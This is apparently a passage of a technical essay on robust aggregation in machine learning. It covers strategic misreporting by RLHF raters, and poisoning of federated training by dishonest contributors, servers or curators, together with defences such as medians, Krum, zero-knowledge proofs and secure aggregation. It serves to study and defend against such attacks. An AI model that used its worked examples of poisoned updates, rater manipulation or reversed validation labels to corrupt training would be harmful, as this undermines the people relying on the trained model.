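The average fails this test. If four raters answer 4, 5, 5 and 6 and a fifth wants the result to be 6, an honest answer of 6 gives an average of 5.2, but an answer of 10 raises it to 6. The median is 5 whatever the fifth rater answers. But with an even number of raters, the usual median is the midpoint between the two central answers, and exaggeration can move it. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this, in effect, by adding a fictitious rater.

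When answers have several dimensions, the geometric median is no longer strategyproof. Each rater pulls the result equally hard towards the position they report, but can change the direction of the pull by misreporting it. In a simple example with three raters, lying brings the result up to 1.15 times closer to what the liar wants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this factor has no general upper limit, although the largest gains require the liar's preferred result to be in a very particular place.

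With many raters, if the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, a liar can bring the geometric median closer to their preferred point by a factor of at most about 1 + α. The value of α depends on how uneven the distribution is, which is measured by comparing how sharply the average distance to the reports curves in different directions around the geometric median. If it curves equally in every direction, α is 0 and lying gains nothing. If the sharpest curvature is four times the gentlest, α is between 0.25 and 3.

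Raters who care most about the most divisive issues have the strongest incentive to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that exaggeration can make the reports more polarised, which rewards further exaggeration, until the vote is in effect about a single issue. Rescaling the dimensions before taking the median can reduce this incentive, but they leave open how to find the right scaling.

The coordinate-wise median does better because a single rater gains nothing by lying, although a group could still gain by coordinating its lies. But its result may resemble nobody's answer, as in the earlier example where it returned (0, 0, 0). If the three vectors in that example were proposals for dividing a budget among three projects, the coordinate-wise median would allocate nothing, while the geometric median would give each project a third. A curator who expects strategic raters might therefore prefer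 the coordinate-wise median, while one who needs a coherent combination might prefer the geometric median.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied the problem for the kind of preference data used to train language models. Their curator wants to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. They proved that a single strategic rater can make an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains control by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

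Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. For ten raters this is a tenth, however many comparisons they make. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a system that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The theorem doesn't rule out medians because their use relies on a further assumption, that each rater has a favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it.

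The researchers' own method therefore adds assumptions too, including that the model can achieve any combination of features within certain ranges. It estimates what each rater values, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. If there are d features and each rater makes n comparisons, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), leaving aside logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. The loss in average satisfaction is at most proportional to

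√(d/k) + k·√(d/n),

with similar omissions. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, so a curator who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the people the model is meant to serve. Their method can discourage raters from lying, but it cannot correct for a curator who recruited the wrong group. If all the raters are adults and half of the chatbot's users are teenagers, the result will reflect only what adults want, even if every rating is honest.

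## What if the curator or the server is dishonest?

Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable server in a footnote and suggested replicating it to remove the risk. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, added MultiKrum and Bulyan to TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. They also trusted the server, again in a footnote, and named four earlier papers that did the same, including those that introduced Krum and Bulyan. Their software needed a patch to make this assumption plausible, because TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run code on any other, so a hostile worker could overwrite the model without sending a gradient.

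Replication works better for servers than for contributors. Blanchard and colleagues explain that having every machine repeat the same gradient computation saves no work, and that having machines only vote on an update does not establish whether it came from real data. Aggregation takes much less computation, and anyone with the same inputs can repeat it exactly.

### A broken rule or a false standard

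A dishonest server can ignore the agreed aggregation rule. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) note in *PRoVeFL* that it can drop or alter honest updates, give some contributors extra weight, or favour attackers it is working with. Wei and Liu (2024) note in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* that it can also change the objective. If the contributors cannot check the result, it makes no difference whether the agreed rule is Krum or the median.

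A dishonest curator can do harm even when the server follows every instruction. Fung and colleagues warned that a curator could submit a junk validation set to TorMentor. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses and is correct for 80% of patients, but the curator has swapped every label in the validation set. The measured error is then 80%. An honest update that raises the true accuracy to 81% also raises the measured error to 81%, adding one point to the sender's total. After three such rounds, the sender passes the 2% threshold and gets harder puzzles, while a hospital that makes the model worse goes unpunished.

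FLTrust fails in the same way. In the earlier example with two parameters, the server's own update was (1, 0). If the curator reverses the trusted labels, the server might compute (−1, 0). Both honest contributors then get a trust score of zero. Only the attacker's update, (−50, 0), still counts, and the aggregate becomes (−1, 0).

Krum and the median-based rules use no trusted data, so the curator has less to falsify. But the curator still chooses the objective and decides who may join. For some rules, it also sets f, the assumed number of malicious contributors, and could deliberately set it too low.

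### Several servers instead of one

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) replaces the single server with at least 3f + 1 machines, where f is now the number of dishonest servers, so four servers can tolerate one that is dishonest. In systems of this kind, each server aggregates the gradients and updates its own copy of the model. The servers can then exchange copies and combine them with a robust rule, so that one false copy has little effect.

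In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) found that protecting against dishonest servers as well as dishonest workers added 53% overhead compared with protecting against dishonest workers alone. Communication caused more than 75% of the overhead of Byzantine protection, and the robust rules caused only 11%. Protection also reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

Replication helps only if the servers are independent. Four machines with the same administrator are not, because anyone who steals that administrator's password controls all four.

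### Training without a server

Participants can also exchange models or gradients directly, without a server, with each one aggregating what it receives. A dishonest participant can then send different values to different neighbours, which is the problem Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982.

Attackers are harder to tolerate when messages can be delayed. If up to f of the n participants are attackers, a participant that waits for all n messages may wait forever, because an attacker can stay silent. It therefore has to continue after receiving n − f messages. The f missing messages may be from honest but slow participants, and f of the messages that arrived may be hostile. In that case, the honest messages outnumber the hostile ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

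*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that reaches this limit. It combines the trimmed mean with a broadcast protocol that stops attackers from telling different participants different things. This method made training more than ten times slower. A lighter method, which averages the most tightly packed group of vectors, made training at most 1.7 times slower when participants had similar data, but it requires n ≥ 6f + 1.

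They also proved that differences in data do more harm in this setting. No method can guarantee a final gradient smaller than 2f/(n − f) times the largest difference between honest gradients. With four attackers among 20 participants, that limit is half the largest difference. In the earlier example of general and children's hospitals, which had a server, the error was a quarter of the difference.

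In many networks, participants exchange messages only with a few neighbours, which is called gossip. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, asked how many attackers such a network can tolerate. In their method, each participant subtracts its own value from each neighbour's. If up to f neighbours may be hostile, it shortens any difference longer than the 2f-th longest to that length, then moves its own value by a fraction of the sum.

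Suppose a participant holds 1.0 and its five neighbours send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, with f = 1. The differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 9. The second longest is 0.2, so the participant shortens the 9 to 0.2, and the total becomes 0.4. The participant then moves by a sixth of that total, to 1.07, which is close to the honest average of 1.04. Without the shortening, it would have moved to 2.53.

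The table shows how many attackers each arrangement can tolerate among 20 participants. The gossip figures assume that everyone is connected to everyone else.

| Arrangement | Requirement | Most attackers among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One honest server | n > 2f | 9 |
| Gossip, limit for any method | n > 3f | 6 |
| Gossip with shortened differences | n > 5f | 3 |
| Delayed messages, trimmed mean with broadcast | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 6 |
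| Delayed messages, most tightly packed group | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 3 |

Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical gossip rule can reach the limit of one third.

In a sparse network, both the number of attackers and their positions matter. The analysis uses the network's algebraic connectivity, μ, which is low when cutting a few links would split the honest participants into two groups. If all links have equal weight and an honest participant may have up to b attackers as neighbours, a guarantee based on μ is possible only when μ > 2b. For 20 honest hospitals that are all connected to one another, μ is 20, so b can be as high as 9. If the same hospitals form a ring, each with two honest neighbours, μ is only about 0.1, so a guarantee based on μ can't cover even one attacker.

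Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits this weakness by pushing the two most loosely connected parts of the network in opposite directions. In tests on handwritten digits, it damaged three other gossip methods more than two older attacks did, while their own method resisted it well.

Removing the server creates other problems. If 20 hospitals all write to one another, they send 380 messages per round, compared with 40 through a server. Guerraoui and colleagues found that such systems do not scale. Each hospital also reveals its contributions to its neighbours, which may be competitors.

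### A neutral broker

Brokered learning is a less resource-intensive safeguard, in which a broker runs the training instead of the curator. Fung and Beschastnikh argue that a broker has good reason to be fair, since it would lose the contributors' trust if it leaked data and the curators' business if it damaged models. They suggest that governments or companies could run brokers.

Reputation deters a broker from cheating only if somebody would notice. A broker that drops one hospital's updates might never be caught, since a slightly worse model has many possible causes. In the hospital example from Fung and colleagues, the broker is also less neutral than in the theory, because one of the contributing hospitals runs it.

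A neutral broker does not restrain the curator either. Fung and Beschastnikh would let the curator supply any function for judging contributions, and even an honest broker would enforce a bad one. TorMentor also keeps the curator anonymous, which makes it hard for contributors to judge the curator's motives or hold it responsible.

### Proving that the server followed the rule

Cryptography can replace trust in the server's conduct with a check that anyone can run. A common tool is the Pedersen commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A hospital with a secret number m picks a random number o and publishes

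C = m·G + o·H,

where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. Nobody can work out m from C, and the hospital cannot later pretend that it committed to a different number. Commitments can also be added:

C₁ + C₂ = (m₁ + m₂)·G + (o₁ + o₂)·H.

The result is a commitment to the total, so anyone can check a sum without seeing the numbers in it.

Sums are therefore relatively easy to verify. *EIFL* (2026) lets contributors check that the server has returned the exact sum of their gradients, even if the server is malicious. But a correct sum can still include poisoned gradients. In the earlier example of five hospitals, where one attacker sent −19.2 and brought the total to −15, this kind of check would confirm that −15 is the correct sum.

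Robust rules are harder to prove because they sort and compare secret numbers, and each comparison is expensive. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, therefore designed a rule to suit the proofs:

1. Each contributor publishes a commitment to its update and sends the update itself to the server.
2. The server calculates the cosine between each update and the sum of all of them.
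3. It excludes updates whose cosine is below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest.
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did all this correctly without revealing the updates.

In tests, attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average, and the server could produce a proof that others could check within minutes. The server cannot leave out or replace an update, because the proof covers every commitment from a registered contributor. The server could still add false contributors if it controls the register.

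The proofs also hide which updates the server excluded and how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues do this partly to stop attackers from learning the threshold, but it also means a children's hospital could have its updates rejected in every round without being able to tell from the public record.

### Robust rules need to see what privacy hides

In the system of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server sees every update in full. This is a serious drawback for hospitals, because a curious operator can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates. Secure aggregation prevents this. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original version, in which pairs of contributors share random masks that cancel out in the sum.

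Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. Each pair shares a secret number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The secrets are 50 for A and B, −20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C.

| Hospital | True value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +50 − 20 | 31.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −50 + 30 | −18.8 |
| C | 0.9 | +20 − 30 | −9.1 |

The total, 3.1, is correct, but the median of the three messages, −9.1, is meaningless, and Krum would be comparing random numbers. Fung and colleagues noted in 2018 that secure aggregation does not protect against poisoning.

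One way around the conflict is to make contributors prove that their hidden updates are within a permitted range. *Armadillo* (2025) adds such checks to secure aggregation with a single server. If each of the five hospitals must send a value between −2 and 2, the attacker can send −2 instead of −19.2. The average is then 0.44, compared with 1.05 for the honest hospitals, so the model still moves in the right direction but less than half as far. The attacker can still choose any value within the range, and the curator has to set the range without seeing the honest updates.

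Armadillo's guarantee of a correct result also assumes that the server follows the protocol. The Armadillo paper points out that an earlier system, ACORN-robust, lets the server unmask contributors who misbehave, so a malicious server could accuse an honest contributor to read its update.

Another approach divides the work among several servers, none of which can read the updates alone. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses two servers. Its privacy proof covers a single server that follows the protocol but tries to learn the updates, so it does not apply if the two collude.

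PRoVeFL requires only one honest server out of two or more, and it can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. Each contributor encrypts its update and multiplies it by a secret number r that is the same for everyone. The servers compute on the encrypted values and jointly decrypt the intermediate results they need to compare. Multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of values and scales all distances equally. If r = 7, the values 0.9, 1.0 and 10 become 6.3, 7 and 70, and the 70 is still the outlier. However, a common multiplier does not hide ratios, so anyone who sees 6.3 and 70 can tell that one value is about eleven times the other. Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL is up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier multi-server systems.

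### Noise that mostly cancels

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) avoids heavy cryptography by using masks small enough that a robust rule still works on the masked vectors. In its method, CafCor, each pair of contributors shares a secret random seed. One adds noise generated from the seed and the other subtracts it, and each contributor can also add its own noise. The server receives the noisy momenta and applies a spectral filter that lowers the weights of suspicious vectors. Unlike Sever, this filter needs only f, not a limit on the spread of honest gradients.

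When the filter reduces a contributor's weight, the noise it shares with the others no longer cancels completely, so every attacker adds some error. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the error due to privacy is proportional to

- d/(n²ε²) when contributors trust the server with their data;
- (f + 1)·d/(n²ε²) with CafCor;
- d/(nε²) when contributors trust nobody and add only independent noise.

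Here d is the number of parameters and ε measures the loss of privacy. With 100 contributors and five attackers, the error is six times the trusted server's with CafCor and 100 times the trusted server's with independent noise.

Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor with those numbers. It reached 83% accuracy on digits and 72% on clothing, the same as plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers gave the server their secrets, accuracy on digits fell by eight percentage points. With independent noise alone, accuracy barely exceeded 30%.

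However, the privacy in these tests was very weak. Apart from a small chance of failure, one contributor's data can change the probability of anything the server sees by a factor of at most e^ε. On digits, ε was 27.8, which allows a factor of about a trillion. Stronger privacy would need more noise, which would reduce accuracy further.

"Untrusted" also has a narrow meaning here. CafCor protects honest contributors' data even if the server colludes with attackers to learn about it, but Allouah and colleagues assume that the server applies the filter correctly. CafCor therefore does not stop a dishonest server from corrupting the model.

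### Checking the curator's standard

A proof of correct computation cannot show that the curator chose a good objective or representative trusted data. For example, PRoVeFL can verify that the servers ran FLTrust correctly, but if the curator has reversed the trusted labels, the verified result is still (−1, 0).

Publishing the validation data would let contributors check it for problems. A hospital whose own model is right for 90% of its own patients but only 10% of the curator's would have good reason to question the data. However, attackers could use the published data to design updates that pass the test, which is why Zeno draws its test examples only after the updates arrive. Patient records are also often too sensitive to publish.

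The curator could instead publish a commitment to the validation set before training and reveal the data afterwards to the contributors or an independent auditor. Attackers could not tailor their updates to examples they had not seen, and the curator could not replace the examples halfway through. A commitment does not improve the data, but contributors could refuse to use the model if the data turned out to be poor.

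Contributors could also choose the standard together. Suppose each of five hospitals tests an update on its own patients and reports the change in error, and the server takes the median. Four honest hospitals report −1.2, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8 points, and a dishonest one reports +60. The median is −0.9, so the server would accept the update, whereas the average of +11.2 would lead it to reject a helpful one. No hospital has to share its records, and no single party controls the standard.

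This gives up one of the main advantages of trusted data, that it can work even when most contributors are dishonest. A median of the hospitals' reports needs an honest majority, just as a median of their updates does. The other hospitals can also outvote a children's hospital that correctly reports harm to its patients. Small hospitals' reports would be noisy too. With 200 test X-rays, the standard error could easily be one point, about as large as the improvements in this example.

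An outside body, such as a medical regulator, could hold the validation data instead. The check could then work against a dishonest majority again, but the contributors would have to trust the regulator's choice of patients. Each hospital can rely less on that choice by testing the finished model on its own patients before using it. This would reveal a model that works badly for those patients, but probably not a backdoor.
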